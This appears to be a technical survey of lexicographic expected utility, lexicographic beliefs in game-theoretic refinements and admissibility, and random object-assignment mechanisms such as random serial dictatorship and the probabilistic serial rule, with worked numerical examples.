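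In the helmet example, the action (1, 1) is better than (1, 0), which is better than (0, 0). Full continuity would require some mixture of (1, 1) and (0, 0) to be as good as (1, 0). A mixture that gives (1, 1) with probability *q* has the vector (q, q), which is worse than (1, 0) whenever *q* is below 1 and better when *q* is 1. The weaker axiom permits this failure because the three actions differ in more than one state. It still applies to (1, 1), (1, 0.5) and (1, 0), which differ only in the second state, and an even mixture of the best and the worst is as good as (1, 0.5).

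The proof builds on Hausner's theorem about vectors of expected utilities. Continuity within each state gives a utility function for that state, and because tastes do not depend on the state, the same function works for every state. Each action is then a list of utilities, one per state, and Hausner's theorem represents preferences over these lists by a vector of weighted sums. Raising the utility in one state never makes an action worse, so we can choose nonnegative weights that add up to 1 in each sum. The weights in each sum are therefore probabilities and form one of the agent's beliefs, and the agent never needs more beliefs than there are states.

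As with ranked utilities, mixing an earlier belief into a later one does not change the ranking of actions, so preferences determine only the first belief uniquely. For example, the worker would rank all actions the same way if (0.5, 0.5) replaced (0, 1).

Blume and colleagues illustrate the theory with a die that might land on an edge. The first belief gives each of the six faces a probability of 1/6, and the second gives each of the twelve edges 1/12. One bet pays *v* dollars if the die lands on face 1. Another pays 1 dollar if it lands on face 2 or on any edge. If each dollar has the same utility, the bet on face 1 is better whenever *v* is above 1, even by a cent. If *v* is exactly 1, the bets tie under the first belief, and the second belief favors the other bet because it also pays on edges. The other bet is therefore better whenever *v* is 1 or less, so no value of *v* makes the two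 equally good.

In this example the agent ignores the corners completely, because both beliefs give them probability zero. A third belief giving each corner probability 1/8 would make them count. To ensure that every state counts at some level, Blume and colleagues strengthen the axiom about tastes so that the agent has the same preferences between results in every state, with no exceptions for states it ignores.

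Admissibility then follows. If one action is at least as good as another in every state, its expected utility is at least as high under every belief. If it is also better in some state, its expected utility is higher under the first belief that gives that state positive probability, so its vector is larger.

The agent can also update on any event by dropping every belief that gives the event probability zero and applying the usual formula for conditional probability to the rest. If someone reports that the die did not land on a face, the agent drops the first belief, considers all the edges equally likely, and uses the corners only to break ties.

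An agent that can rank states by likelihood but can't assign them probabilities can use a simpler rule. Blume and colleagues, in their overview, describe a rule by David Kelsey that compares the utilities of two actions in the most likely state, then in the next most likely, and so on. This is the special case in which each belief assigns probability one to a single state, as in the helmet example. An agent with no idea of likelihood can use leximin, which compares the worst results of two actions, then the next worst, and so on. Leximin ranks an action that pays (30, 60, 10, 50) above one that pays (30, 10, 70, 10), because the lowest result, 10, occurs once in the first and twice in the second.

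### Ranked utilities, ranked beliefs, or both

Suppose a worker has one utility function and ranked beliefs, and an accident has probability zero under the first belief. This worker takes an offshore job for any extra pay, however bad an injury would be, because the accident matters only if the options tie under the first belief. If the first belief gives the accident a probability of 1 in a million, the worker weighs that risk against the pay like any expected-utility maximiser. A worker who has one belief and puts health first refuses the job at that probability, whatever it pays.

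Peter Fishburn and Irving LaValle combined the two approaches in a series of papers in the 1990s. Fishburn summarises the theory in *Decision Under Risk and Uncertainty*. Each result has a vector *u* of utilities with *K* levels, and each action has a vector *W* with *J* levels, where *J* is at least as large as *K*. A matrix takes the place of each state's probability:

W(action) = P₁ × u(result in state 1) + P₂ × u(result in state 2) + …

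Each matrix has *J* rows and *K* columns. If the agent has only one belief, each matrix has the state's probability on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the agent has only one utility function, each matrix is a single column that lists the state's probability under each belief.

The combination raises a question that neither simpler theory has to answer. Suppose a worker puts health before money and considers a freak accident infinitely less likely than normal conditions. The worker can order the four considerations in two ways:

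- Order 1 is health in normal conditions, money in normal conditions, health in the accident, money in the accident.
- Order 2 is health in normal conditions, health in the accident, money in normal conditions, money in the accident.

Suppose the offshore job pays 50,000 euros and injures the worker only in the freak accident, and the office job pays 10,000 and is always safe. Write 1 for unhurt and 0 for injured. Under order 1, the offshore job has the vector (1, 50,000, 0, 50,000) and the office job has (1, 10,000, 1, 10,000), so the worker takes the offshore job. Under order 2, the vectors are (1, 0, 50,000, 50,000) and (1, 1, 10,000, 10,000), so the worker takes the office job. A matrix with four rows and two columns can express either order, with the 1 for health in the accident in the third row for order 1 and in the second row for order 2.

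| Theory | A 1 in a million risk of the worst outcome | A state infinitely less likely than the others |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked utilities, one belief | Decides the choice | Cannot be expressed |
| One utility function, ranked beliefs | Weighed against the gains | Breaks ties only |
| Both, with matrices | Decides the choice | Depends on the order of the rows |

Order 1 would permit the drive to the pharmacy only if the driver considered a fatal accident infinitely unlikely. A known risk of 1 in 10 million is an ordinary positive probability, so it would still decide the choice. Ranked beliefs therefore help an agent who puts lives first only with dangers that it can honestly give zero probability in its first belief.

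Cruz Sanchez (2016), in *Generalized Subjective Lexicographic Expected Utility Representation*, allows infinitely many states and levels. The paper also lets attitudes to risk differ between levels, so an agent can become more cautious when it considers catastrophes. In return, its axioms make the stronger assumption that a suitable hierarchy of events exists, whereas Blume and colleagues derive their hierarchy from the weakened continuity axiom.

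Higashi and Hyogo (2008), in *Lexicographic Expected Utility with a Subjective State Space*, study states that exist only in the agent's mind, which an observer has to infer from choices between menus. In their example, a person with a peanut allergy considers it infinitely unlikely that the allergy will disappear. This person prefers a menu with an orange and peanut butter to a menu with the same orange alone, because the peanut butter breaks the tie. But they would give up the peanut butter for an orange that is even slightly more likely to be sweet.

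### Conditional probabilities and infinitesimals

Philosophers and game theorists also handle events with probability zero by using a conditional probability system, which gives the agent a probability distribution for every event it might learn about, including events it considers impossible beforehand. If *V* is part of *T* and *T* is part of *S*, the probability of *V* given *S* must equal the probability of *V* given *T* times the probability of *T* given *S*.

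With finitely many states, such a system contains the same information as a list of beliefs in which no state has positive probability under more than one belief. To get the list from the system, take the agent's initial distribution as the first belief. The second belief is the distribution given that the true state has zero probability under the first, and so on. To recover the distribution given an event, condition the earliest belief that gives the event positive probability. Halpern (2018), in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, credits this result to Hammond and reports an extension to infinitely many states by Wolfgang Spohn. The extension fails if the agent can learn only certain events, such as those a player can observe during a game.

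Agents can use the same information differently. Blume and colleagues point out that the preferences in Roger Myerson's theory of conditional probability systems need not satisfy admissibility. An agent in Myerson's theory uses its second belief only after events have contradicted the first, so beforehand it considers the two helmets equally good. An agent with lexicographic beliefs uses the second belief immediately to break the tie.

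Overlapping beliefs can represent some preferences that no conditional probability system on the same states can. Halpern's example has two states, with a first belief of (1/2, 1/2) and a second of (1, 0). The agent prefers a prize of 1 in state 1 to the same prize in state 2, but prefers any larger prize in state 2 to the prize of 1 in state 1.

Infinitesimal probabilities can represent lexicographic beliefs. Suppose the first belief gives states 1 and 2 equal probability, and the second gives state 1 probability 1. If we give the first belief a weight of 1 − ε and the second a weight of ε, where ε is a positive infinitesimal, state 1 has probability 1/2 + ε/2 and state 2 has 1/2 − ε/2. A bet on state 1 is then better than a bet on state 2 with the same prize, but any real increase in the prize for state 2 reverses the ranking. Halpern proves that infinitesimal probabilities and lexicographic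 beliefs are equivalent if there are finitely many states, and that infinitesimal probabilities are more general if there are infinitely many.

Independence is harder to define for lexicographic beliefs than for ordinary probabilities. Suppose an agent's first belief about two coins gives each of the four results a probability of 1/4, and its second gives 1/2 to two heads and 1/2 to two tails. The coins are independent under the first belief, but if the agent learns how one coin landed, it prefers to bet that the other landed the same way. Blume and colleagues distinguish three definitions of independence. The weakest requires independence only in the first belief. A stronger one requires that learning about one coin never change preferences between bets on the other. The strongest requires that the beliefs can be represented by probabilities that can include infinitesimals, with the probability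 of each pair of results exactly equal to the product of the probabilities for the two coins.

### Unlikely actions in games

In a game, each player is uncertain about what the others will do, so the others' actions are the states. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Game theorists consider some of these equilibria unreasonable and have proposed stricter definitions, called refinements, to exclude them.

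Reinhard Selten's *perfect equilibrium* (1975) requires each strategy to remain a best reply when the other players make certain mistakes with small probability. In two-player games this excludes exactly the equilibria in which a player uses a weakly dominated strategy. Myerson's *proper equilibrium* (1978) adds that players make mistakes that lower their own payoff more much less often than mistakes that lower it less.

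Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991), in *Lexicographic Probabilities and Equilibrium Refinements*, use ranked beliefs instead of the mistakes. In a lexicographic Nash equilibrium, each player's first belief matches what the other player does, and each player's strategy is best under the whole list of beliefs. Without further conditions, this gives the same strategies as ordinary Nash equilibrium. For two players, they prove that an equilibrium is perfect exactly when suitable beliefs give every action a positive probability at some level of the list. It is proper exactly when these beliefs also respect preferences, meaning that if Bob prefers one of his actions to another, Ann considers the preferred one infinitely more likely.

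One of their games shows the difference. Ann chooses a row and Bob a column, and each cell lists Ann's payoff and then Bob's.

| | Left | Center | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **Middle** | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 3 |

The three Nash equilibria are Top and Left, Middle and Center, and Bottom and Right.

Top and Left is not perfect, because Middle weakly dominates Top. Middle is as good as Top if Bob plays Left, and better otherwise.

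The pair (Middle, Center) is perfect. Let Ann's list of beliefs be Center, then Left, then Right. Her payoffs, in that order, are (2, 1, 2) from Middle, (2, 0, 3) from Bottom and (1, 1, 1) from Top, so Middle is best. The game is symmetric, so Center is best for Bob if his list is Middle, Top, Bottom. But this list does not respect Ann's preferences. Since she expects Center, she prefers Bottom, which pays 2, to Top, which pays 1, so Bob should put Bottom ahead of Top. Center and Right then still tie against Middle, but against Bottom Right pays 3 and Center pays 2, so Bob switches to Right. The pair is therefore not proper.

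The pair (Bottom, Right) is a proper equilibrium. If Ann's list is Right, Center, Left, her payoff vectors are (3, 2, 0) for Bottom, (2, 2, 1) for Middle and (1, 1, 1) for Top. She therefore prefers Bottom to Middle and Middle to Top, and Bob's list should rank her actions in the same order.

Lexicographic beliefs serve the same purpose as the mistakes players make in Selten's model. As with weights on safety, putting small enough positive weights on the lower-ranked beliefs reproduces the strict preferences in any finite list of choices. For instance, Ann prefers Middle if she expects Bob to play Center with probability 0.989, Left with 0.01 and Right with 0.001.

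Some equilibria require overlapping beliefs, in which the same action has positive probability in more than one belief. Suppose Ann randomises between Top and Bottom, and Bob plays Left and Center with probability one half each and never plays Right. Top pays Ann 2 more than Bottom against Left or Right, and 2 less against Center. Her first belief matches Bob's play and makes her indifferent, as she must be to randomise. If her second belief put probability one on Right, she would strictly prefer Top. A second belief with one half on Center and one half on Right keeps her indifferent, but Center then appears in both beliefs.

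With three or more players, Blume and colleagues also require, for both refinements, that all players derive their beliefs from one common list and that those beliefs satisfy the strongest of the three definitions of independence.

### Removing weakly dominated actions repeatedly

Another way to solve the game is to delete weakly dominated actions until none are left. The first round removes Top and Left. In the remaining game, Bottom gives Ann a payoff of 2 or 3, while Middle always gives her 2, so the second round removes Middle. It also removes Center for the same reason, which leaves only Bottom and Right.

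Larry Samuelson pointed out a difficulty in 1992 with a seemingly natural justification for this procedure, that the players are rational, think that the others are rational, and so on. If Ann avoids weakly dominated actions because she considers everything possible, she must give Left some probability. But if she is sure that Bob also avoids them, she must give Left probability zero.

Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler (2008), in *Admissibility in Games*, resolve this with lexicographic beliefs. Ann can put Left last in her list, so that she neither excludes it nor takes it as seriously as the rest. They say a player assumes an event if the player considers it infinitely more likely to happen than not. They call a player rational if the player's action is best under beliefs that rule nothing out.

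Assumption differs from ordinary belief because a player can assume an event without assuming another event that contains it. Suppose Ann's first belief puts probability one on state 1 and her second puts one half on each of states 2 and 3. She assumes state 1 but not "state 1 or 2", because she considers state 2 no more likely than state 3.

The result depends on which beliefs the players think the others might have. Suppose Ann is sure that Bob has the list Middle, Top, Bottom. Center is then his only rational action, so Left and Right are both irrational. Ann can assume that Bob is rational and still put Left ahead of Right, which makes Middle her best action. The outcome Middle and Center is therefore consistent with rationality and with every further level of assumption, although repeated deletion removes it. Brandenburger and colleagues characterise all such outcomes as self-admissible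 sets. The main conditions are that no action in the set is weakly dominated, either in the whole game or when the other player keeps to the set.

Suppose Ann instead allows for every belief that Bob might have. Some of those beliefs make Right his best action, and none makes Left rational. If she assumes that Bob is rational, she must now put both Center and Right ahead of Left, so she plays Bottom. In general, if the players allow for all possible beliefs, rationality and *m* levels of assumption lead to exactly the actions that survive *m* + 1 rounds of deletion. In this game, one level is enough.

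Brandenburger and colleagues also prove that, under a further condition, players who allow for all possible beliefs cannot carry the reasoning through infinitely many levels. Ann would have to consider "Bob is rational" infinitely more likely than its opposite, then do the same for "Bob is rational and assumes that I am", and so on forever. Each event is smaller than the one before, so each needs its own step in Ann's list of beliefs, and her finite list cannot have enough steps. This result matters more for finding one condition that explains the procedure in all games than for any particular finite game, where deletion stops after finitely many rounds.

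The further condition is that players whose beliefs are described as similar really do have similar beliefs. This is also called continuity, but it is unrelated to the axiom about lotteries. *Common Assumption of Rationality* (Keisler and Lee, 2011) drops the condition and shows that infinitely many levels of assumption are then possible and lead to exactly the actions that survive repeated deletion. The paper also proves that any description of the players without this condition has the same beliefs as some description that meets it, though the two differ in how demanding they are about what counts as ruling nothing out. It concludes that the impossibility arises because players are too cautious about assuming anything, not because they know too little about each other. This weakens the impossibility result, but makes the justification for repeated deletion depend on a technical choice that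 is hard to interpret as a fact about people.

Dekel, Friedenberg and Siniscalchi (2016), in *Lexicographic beliefs and assumption*, question a different part of the theory, the requirement that a player's beliefs do not overlap. Someone may be confident that a coin is fair and still think it might favor heads, and these two beliefs overlap. They extend the definition of assumption to overlapping beliefs and find that the main results, including the impossibility, still hold.

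Other researchers change the notion of belief. Catonini and De Vito (2021) obtain repeated deletion from what they call cautious belief. *Admissibility and event-rationality* replaces lexicographic beliefs with a list of sets of the other players' actions, which each player uses to break ties. Rationality of this kind and common belief in it lead to one round of deleting weakly dominated actions, followed by repeated deletion of strictly dominated actions. In the game above, this removes only Top and Left, because Middle is as good as Bottom against Center. Ann may therefore still play Middle.

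## Assigning objects by lottery

When a housing office assigns rooms by lottery, the students are playing a game, because each student's chances depend on what the others report. Suppose there are as many rooms as students, each student gets one room, nobody pays, and the office asks students only to rank the rooms. If two students rank the same room first, giving it to one outright would be unfair to the other, so the office gives each a chance of getting it.

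The office needs a mechanism, a rule that turns the reported rankings into an outcome or a lottery. Ideally the mechanism is strategyproof, meaning that no one can gain by misreporting. Its results should also be Pareto efficient, so that no change would make someone better off without making someone else worse off, and envy-free, so that no one prefers another person's chances to their own. These properties depend on how people compare lotteries, so Cho defines a separate version of each for stochastic dominance, the downward rule and the upward rule. Strategyproofness is most demanding under stochastic dominance, because telling the truth must then be best for every utility function that fits a person's ranking.

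### Two ways to run the lottery

Under random serial dictatorship, the office puts the students in a random order, and each in turn gets the remaining room they ranked highest. No student can gain by lying, because a student's ranking does not affect which rooms are left when their turn comes, and an honest ranking gets them their favourite of those rooms.

The probabilistic serial rule, or serial rule for short, treats each room as a cake of size 1. From time 0 to time 1, each student eats from their favorite remaining cake at a speed of one cake per unit of time. A student's chance of getting a room is the share of its cake they have eaten. Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2001), in *A new solution to the random assignment problem*, made this rule the main alternative to random serial dictatorship.

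Suppose persons 1 and 2 rank three rooms a, b, c from best to worst, and person 3 ranks them b, c, a. Under the serial rule, persons 1 and 2 start by acquiring probability shares of a, and person 3 starts by acquiring shares of b.

- At time 1/2, a runs out and half of b is left. Persons 1 and 2 join person 3 at b.
- Three people finish the remaining half of b in 1/6 of a unit of time, so b runs out at time 2/3.
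- All three then eat c until time 1 and get 1/3 of it each.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Person 2 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Person 3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Random serial dictatorship gives the same chances here. Person 1, for instance, gets object a in three of the six possible orders, b in one and c in two.

The serial rule produces chances of getting each room, but the office has to hand out whole rooms. Garrett Birkhoff and John von Neumann proved that for any table of chances whose rows and columns each add up to 1, some lottery over complete assignments produces those chances. In this example, drawing one of the six orders at random is such a lottery.

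### When lying pays

Suppose person 1 falsely reports b, a, c. Under the serial rule, persons 1 and 3 now eat b together and finish it at time 1/2. Person 1 moves on to a, which person 2 has half eaten, and the two of them finish it at time 3/4. Person 1 then eats c for the remaining quarter.

| Rule | Person 1 reports | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial | a, b, c (true) | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
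| Serial | b, a, c (false) | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Random serial dictatorship | a, b, c (true) | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Random serial dictatorship | b, a, c (false) | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Let person 1's utilities be 1 for a, *v* for b and 0 for c. Under the serial rule, person 1's expected utility is 1/2 + *v*/6 from telling the truth and 1/4 + *v*/2 from lying, so lying is better if *v* is above 3/4. Someone who follows the downward rule tells the truth, because lying halves the chance of a. Someone who follows the upward rule lies, because lying cuts the chance of c from 1/3 to 1/4.

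The lie lowers person 1's chance of c because the better rooms last longer, so person 1 starts on c later. Room a has only one eater until time 1/2, so it runs out at time 3/4 instead of 1/2. Under random serial dictatorship, the same lie moves a chance of 1/3 from a to b and leaves the chance of c unchanged, so the truth dominates the lie.

The lie adds v/3 − 1/4 to expected utility, so even someone with a high *v* gains less than 1/12 of the difference in utility between the best and the worst room. Lying can also leave person 1 worse off if they are wrong about the others. If person 3 also ranks the rooms a, b, c, telling the truth gives person 1 chances of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and lying gives (0, 2/3, 1/3), which is worse for every *v*. If person 1 thinks that person 3 is equally likely to report either ranking, lying raises person 1's expected utility only if *v* is above 7/8.

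### What random serial dictatorship wastes

*Random Serial Dictatorship versus Probabilistic Serial Rule* (Hosseini, Larson and Cohen, 2018) repeats an example by Bogomolnaia and Moulin with four people and four rooms. Persons 1 and 2 rank the rooms a, b, c, d, and persons 3 and 4 rank them b, a, d, c.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persons 1 and 2, serial rule | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
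| Persons 1 and 2, random serial dictatorship | 5/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 |
| Persons 3 and 4, serial rule | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Persons 3 and 4, random serial dictatorship | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 | 5/12 |

Everyone is better off under the serial rule than under random serial dictatorship, whatever their utilities. Random serial dictatorship gives person 1 a 1/12 chance of b and person 3 a 1/12 chance of a, and both would gain by swapping these chances.

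They can't make this swap after the draw. Person 1 gets b only by choosing second, after person 2 has taken a, so person 3 has neither a nor b to offer. Each assignment that random serial dictatorship can produce is Pareto efficient, a property called ex-post efficiency, but the lottery over these assignments is not efficient under stochastic dominance.

Random serial dictatorship can also cause envy. In another example from Hosseini and colleagues, person 1 ranks the rooms a, c, b, person 2 ranks them a, b, c, and person 3 ranks them b, a, c. Under random serial dictatorship, person 2 has chances of (1/2, 1/6, 1/3) for a, b and c, and person 3 has (0, 5/6, 1/6). If c is worth 0 to person 2 and b is worth more than 3/4 as much as a, person 2 envies person 3. Under the serial rule, person 2 has (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) and person 3 has (0, 3/4, 1/4), so person 2 does not envy person 3, whatever utilities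 fit person 2's ranking.

Nobody who follows the downward rule envies anyone else under random serial dictatorship. To see why person 2 does not envy person 3, we can compare each order with the one in which they trade places. Whenever person 3 gets person 2's favourite room in one order, person 2 gets it in the other, so person 2 has at least as high a chance of getting it. If the chances are equal, the same comparison works for the next room on person 2's list, and so on.

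The waste may be small in practice. Hosseini and colleagues report that Parag Pathak compared the two rules on data from New York City's public schools and found that many students did better under the serial rule, but the difference was small. They also cite Yeon-Koo Che and Fuhito Kojima's result that the two rules become equivalent as the number of copies of each object, such as seats in each school, grows without limit.

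### No rule has every advantage

Bogomolnaia and Moulin also proved that with four or more people, no rule can be both efficient and strategyproof under stochastic dominance while giving the same lottery to any two people who report the same ranking. This last condition, called equal treatment of equals, is weaker than envy-freeness.

Ben Zaquen and Holzman (2026), in *The Domain of RSD Characterization by Efficiency, Symmetry, and Strategy-Proofness*, show that with four people and four objects, random serial dictatorship is the only rule that is ex-post efficient and strategyproof and treats equals equally. This gives a short proof that no rule meets all of Bogomolnaia and Moulin's conditions in that case. Efficiency under stochastic dominance implies ex-post efficiency, so such a rule would have to be random serial dictatorship, which is wasteful in the example with four rooms.

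With more people, suppose each additional person has a favourite object that everyone else ranks last. An efficient rule must give these people their favourites for certain, since otherwise they could trade chances with whoever might get those objects. The other four people are left with four objects, and the same contradiction follows.

The serial rule avoids the impossibility if people follow the downward rule. It is efficient and envy-free even under stochastic dominance, and Cho proves that it is strategyproof under the downward rule for any number of people and any reports by the others. Cho concludes that the impossibility depends critically on how we extend rankings to lotteries. The serial rule does not avoid the impossibility under the upward rule, because person 1 gains by lying.

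Another approach is to limit the rankings that people can have. In *A simple random assignment problem with a unique solution* (Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2002), everyone ranks the objects in the same order, and people differ only in the point below which they would rather have nothing, which each person knows privately. The serial rule is then efficient and strategyproof and treats equals equally, all under stochastic dominance.

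### Is random serial dictatorship the only choice?

An office that insists on strategyproofness under stochastic dominance has to accept some waste. For many years it was an open question whether random serial dictatorship is the only rule that combines this strategyproofness with ex-post efficiency and equal treatment of equals. Christian Basteck and Lars Ehlers showed in 2025 that it is not if there are at least five people and five objects. Ben Zaquen and Holzman settled the remaining cases. Random serial dictatorship is the only such rule if there are at most three people, with any number of objects, or exactly four people and four objects. They construct alternatives for every other size.

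Alternatives to random serial dictatorship are possible because, for some combinations of rankings, it makes lying strictly worse than telling the truth. A designer can therefore change the probabilities slightly without giving anyone a reason to lie. The designer starts with a rule that becomes random serial dictatorship when its roles are assigned at random, makes such changes to it, and then assigns the roles at random to restore equal treatment. Adding requirements, such as that people cannot change others' chances without changing their own, does not make random serial dictatorship the only possible rule in large enough problems.

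Basteck's *An Axiomatization of the Random Priority Rule* (2025) characterizes random serial dictatorship, which it calls random priority, in a different way. It considers the lottery over complete assignments, which contains more information than a table of chances. According to Ben Zaquen and Holzman, the result is that random serial dictatorship is the only rule that satisfies ex-post efficiency, equal treatment of equals and a monotonicity condition on this lottery.

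Despite these results, the rules remain hard to improve. Ben Zaquen and Holzman list several requirements that no rule can meet together if any one of them is strengthened. For instance, no rule is strategyproof, ex-post efficient and envy-free, and no rule treats equals equally, is ex-post efficient and prevents groups from gaining by lying together.

### Truthful under both lexicographic rules

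Cho proves that a mechanism is strategyproof under stochastic dominance exactly when it is strategyproof under both the downward and upward lexicographic rules. This is surprising because these rules describe only extreme attitudes to chance, and one might expect a person with moderate utilities to gain from some lies that people with either extreme attitude would not.

The proof starts with small lies, in which a person swaps two adjacent objects in their ranking. Suppose the true ranking is a, b, c, d and the person reports a, c, b, d.

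1. Under the downward rule, the chance of a cannot change. If the lie raised it, the person would lie, and if the lie lowered it, someone whose true ranking was a, c, b, d would gain by reporting a, b, c, d.
2. Under the upward rule, the chance of d cannot change, for the same reason.
3. Only the chances of b and c can therefore change, and they change by equal and opposite amounts. Since the lie must not pay, it can only move probability from b to c.

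Telling the truth therefore dominates every such lie. Any larger lie can be built from a series of swaps between neighbours, each of which moves an object the person likes less above one they like more. Each swap shifts probability from the better object to the worse one, so the lottery gets worse at every step. A designer with 15 objects can therefore check a person's incentives by comparing 15 lotteries, one for the truth and one for each swap, instead of more than a trillion, one for each possible ranking.

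Person 1's lie also swaps two adjacent objects in the ranking. It moves probability from a to b, as the downward rule requires, but it changes the chance of getting c, which the upward rule forbids.

The equivalence can fail if people may report only certain rankings. In one of Cho's examples, the only possible reports are 1, 2, 3, 4 and its reverse. A person's chances of getting objects 1 to 4 are (0.2, 0.2, 0.6, 0) after the first report and (0, 0.6, 0.2, 0.2) after the second. A person whose true ranking is 1, 2, 3, 4 tells the truth under the downward rule because it gives a higher chance of the best object (0.2 instead of 0), and under the upward rule because it gives a lower chance of the worst object (0 instead of 0.2). But the truth gives a 40% chance of getting one of the best two objects and the lie gives 60%, so someone who cares mainly about getting either of them will lie.

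### Efficiency is the same under every rule

Cho proves that the same assignments of chances are efficient under stochastic dominance, the downward rule and the upward rule.

All three versions amount to the absence of a trading cycle. An arrow runs from object *y* to object *x* if someone prefers *x* to *y* and has a positive chance of getting *y*. If the arrows form a cycle, the people involved can trade small chances around it, and each gets a lottery that dominates their old one. In the four-room example, random serial dictatorship produces such a cycle, with an arrow from b to a for person 1 and one from a to b for person 3.

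Conversely, suppose some change benefits at least one person under the downward rule and harms no one. Whoever gains must get a higher chance of some object *x*, so someone else loses some chance of *x*. That person must be compensated with a higher chance of an object they prefer to *x*. Someone else then loses some chance of that object and must be compensated in the same way. Since there are finitely many objects, the chain eventually returns to one already visited, forming a cycle. For the upward rule, the argument moves down people's rankings instead of up.

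Schulman and Vazirani write that fewer allocations are efficient under the downward rule than under stochastic dominance, while Hosseini and colleagues write that an allocation can be efficient under the downward rule but not under stochastic dominance. Cho's proof rules out both differences when everyone gets one object. One of Schulman and Vazirani's own results also suggests that the same allocations are efficient under both rules. They show that letting people eat at different speeds that vary over time can produce every allocation that is efficient under the downward rule, and Bogomolnaia and Moulin had shown the same for stochastic dominance.

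An office can also set a different speed for each object. If single rooms are in high demand, it could let students eat double rooms faster, which rewards those who prefer them. Cho shows that the result is still efficient, and envy-free under the downward rule. But if the speeds differ too much, even people who follow the downward rule can gain by lying.

### Goods that people can divide

Schulman and Vazirani extend the serial rule to divisible goods, such as hours on different machines. Each person is due a fixed total, which may differ between people, and supplies may differ between goods. In their synchronized greedy mechanism, someone due 3 hours eats at speed 3 and someone due 1 hour eats at speed 1, always from their best remaining good, so everyone finishes at time 1. When supplies are equal and everyone is due an amount of 1, this is the serial rule.

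People who are due equal amounts never envy each other, even when their shares are compared by stochastic dominance. Take the best *k* goods on a person's list, for any *k*, and let *t* be the time when the last of them runs out. Until then, the person eats nothing else. The others eat at the same speed and can eat these goods only until *t*, so nobody gets more of them in total.

Schulman and Vazirani prove that the mechanism is strategyproof under the downward rule, provided that the smallest supply of any good is at least as large as the largest amount due to any person. Suppose Ann lies, and let B be the best good that she would have received some of if she had told the truth but now asks for later. Goods that would have run out before B still run out at least as early, so the other people who want B turn to it no later than before, while Ann turns to it later. By the time B would have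 run out, she has therefore eaten less of it and the others have eaten at least as much as before. Ann has to share any B that is left with them, so she ends up with less of B and no more of any good she likes better.

The last step requires someone else to be eating B, which the supply condition guarantees. Without that condition, Ann may have a good to herself and can safely leave it for later. Suppose Ann and Bob are each due 1.5 units, and there is one unit each of A, B and C. Ann ranks them A, B, C, and Bob ranks them B, C, A. If both report truthfully, Ann eats all of A while Bob eats all of B, and they split C, so Ann gets (1, 0, 0.5). If Ann reports B, A, C, she and Bob first split B, and then she eats all of A while he eats C. She gets (1, 0.5, 0), which is better under any of the comparison rules.

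By the same reasoning, if the amounts of a group's members add up to no more than the smallest supply, the group cannot lie in a way that benefits one member and harms none. For example, if every school in a system has at least 30 seats, no group of up to 30 students who follow the downward rule can gain by coordinating their reports. The result does not hold for people who want goods in fixed proportions, such as equal parts of A and B.

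Saban and Sethuraman (2014), in *A note on object allocation under lexicographic preferences*, studied whether another mechanism could do without the supply condition. When everyone is due one unit, the condition requires at least one unit of every good. According to Schulman and Vazirani's summary, for any supply of one good below one unit, there are supplies of the other goods and rankings for which no mechanism is efficient, envy-free and strategyproof under the downward rule. The condition is therefore tight, although some problems that violate it still allow all three properties. In those problems, the synchronized greedy mechanism has them too.

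Saban and Sethuraman found that mechanisms other than the serial rule can also have the three properties. They also proved that no mechanism has all three if people may be indifferent between objects, even if the supply of each object is 1. This limits the downward rule as a way around the impossibility, since a student may well not care which of two identical rooms they get.

### How much the guarantee is worth

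Strategyproofness under the downward rule covers more people than the few who would give up a large chance of their second choice for a tiny increase in their chance of the first. Mennle and Seuken show that, for any given number of people and objects, a mechanism is strategyproof under the downward rule exactly when there is a positive number *r* such that telling the truth is best for everyone who values each object at no more than *r* times any better one, with the worst object valued at 0.

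This is because people can report only finitely many rankings, so any lie that changes a person's chance of getting an object changes it by at least some fixed amount δ > 0. If each object is worth at most δ times as much as the one ranked above it, then, as with rounded probabilities, a lie that the downward rule rejects never raises expected utility.

This argument guarantees only a small *r*, but the serial rule allows a much larger one. Mennle and Seuken calculate that the largest *r* that works is 3/4 for three people and three objects, which is the threshold in person 1's case, and 1/2 for four people and four objects. Someone with evenly spaced utilities therefore cannot gain by lying in the smaller problem. In the larger one, the second object is worth two thirds as much as the first, so lying helps for some reports by the others. The largest *r* that works rises toward 1 as the number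 of copies of each object grows, and at *r* = 1 the mechanism is strategyproof for everyone.

They use the same measure to compare two versions of the Boston mechanism, which many school districts use. All students apply to their first choice, and each school accepts applicants in order of priority until it is full. In the classic version, rejected students then apply to their second choice, even if it is already full, and so on. In the adaptive version, they apply to their favorite school that still has seats. If a lottery decides priorities, the adaptive version is strategyproof under the downward rule. Its *r* is 1/2 for three schools with three, six or nine students, so *r* does not seem to grow with the number of students. The classic version is not strategyproof even under the downward rule if there are at least four students and four schools, and exactly as many seats as students.

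A small amount of randomness can discourage people from lying about their preferences. Chakrabarty and Swamy (2013), in *Welfare Maximization and Truthfulness in Mechanism Design with Ordinal Preferences*, start with any rule that picks one outcome for certain. They apply the rule with probability 1 − ε. Otherwise they choose a person at random and give that person one of their choices, with each choice slightly more likely than the one below it. Lying then always lowers a person's chance of getting the best object they moved down in their ranking.

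This makes the mechanism strategyproof under the downward rule, for any ε above zero, if the original rule is pseudomonotone. Roughly, a rule is pseudomonotone if a lie that leaves someone's first *k* choices unchanged never gets them a better outcome that is also among their best *k* + 1. Plurality voting, where the option with the most first places wins, is pseudomonotone because a lie has no effect unless it changes the voter's first choice, and withdrawing a vote from one's favourite cannot make it win. Conversely, if a mechanism is strategyproof under the downward rule and, whatever people report, chooses the same outcome as some rule more than half the time, that rule must be pseudomonotone.

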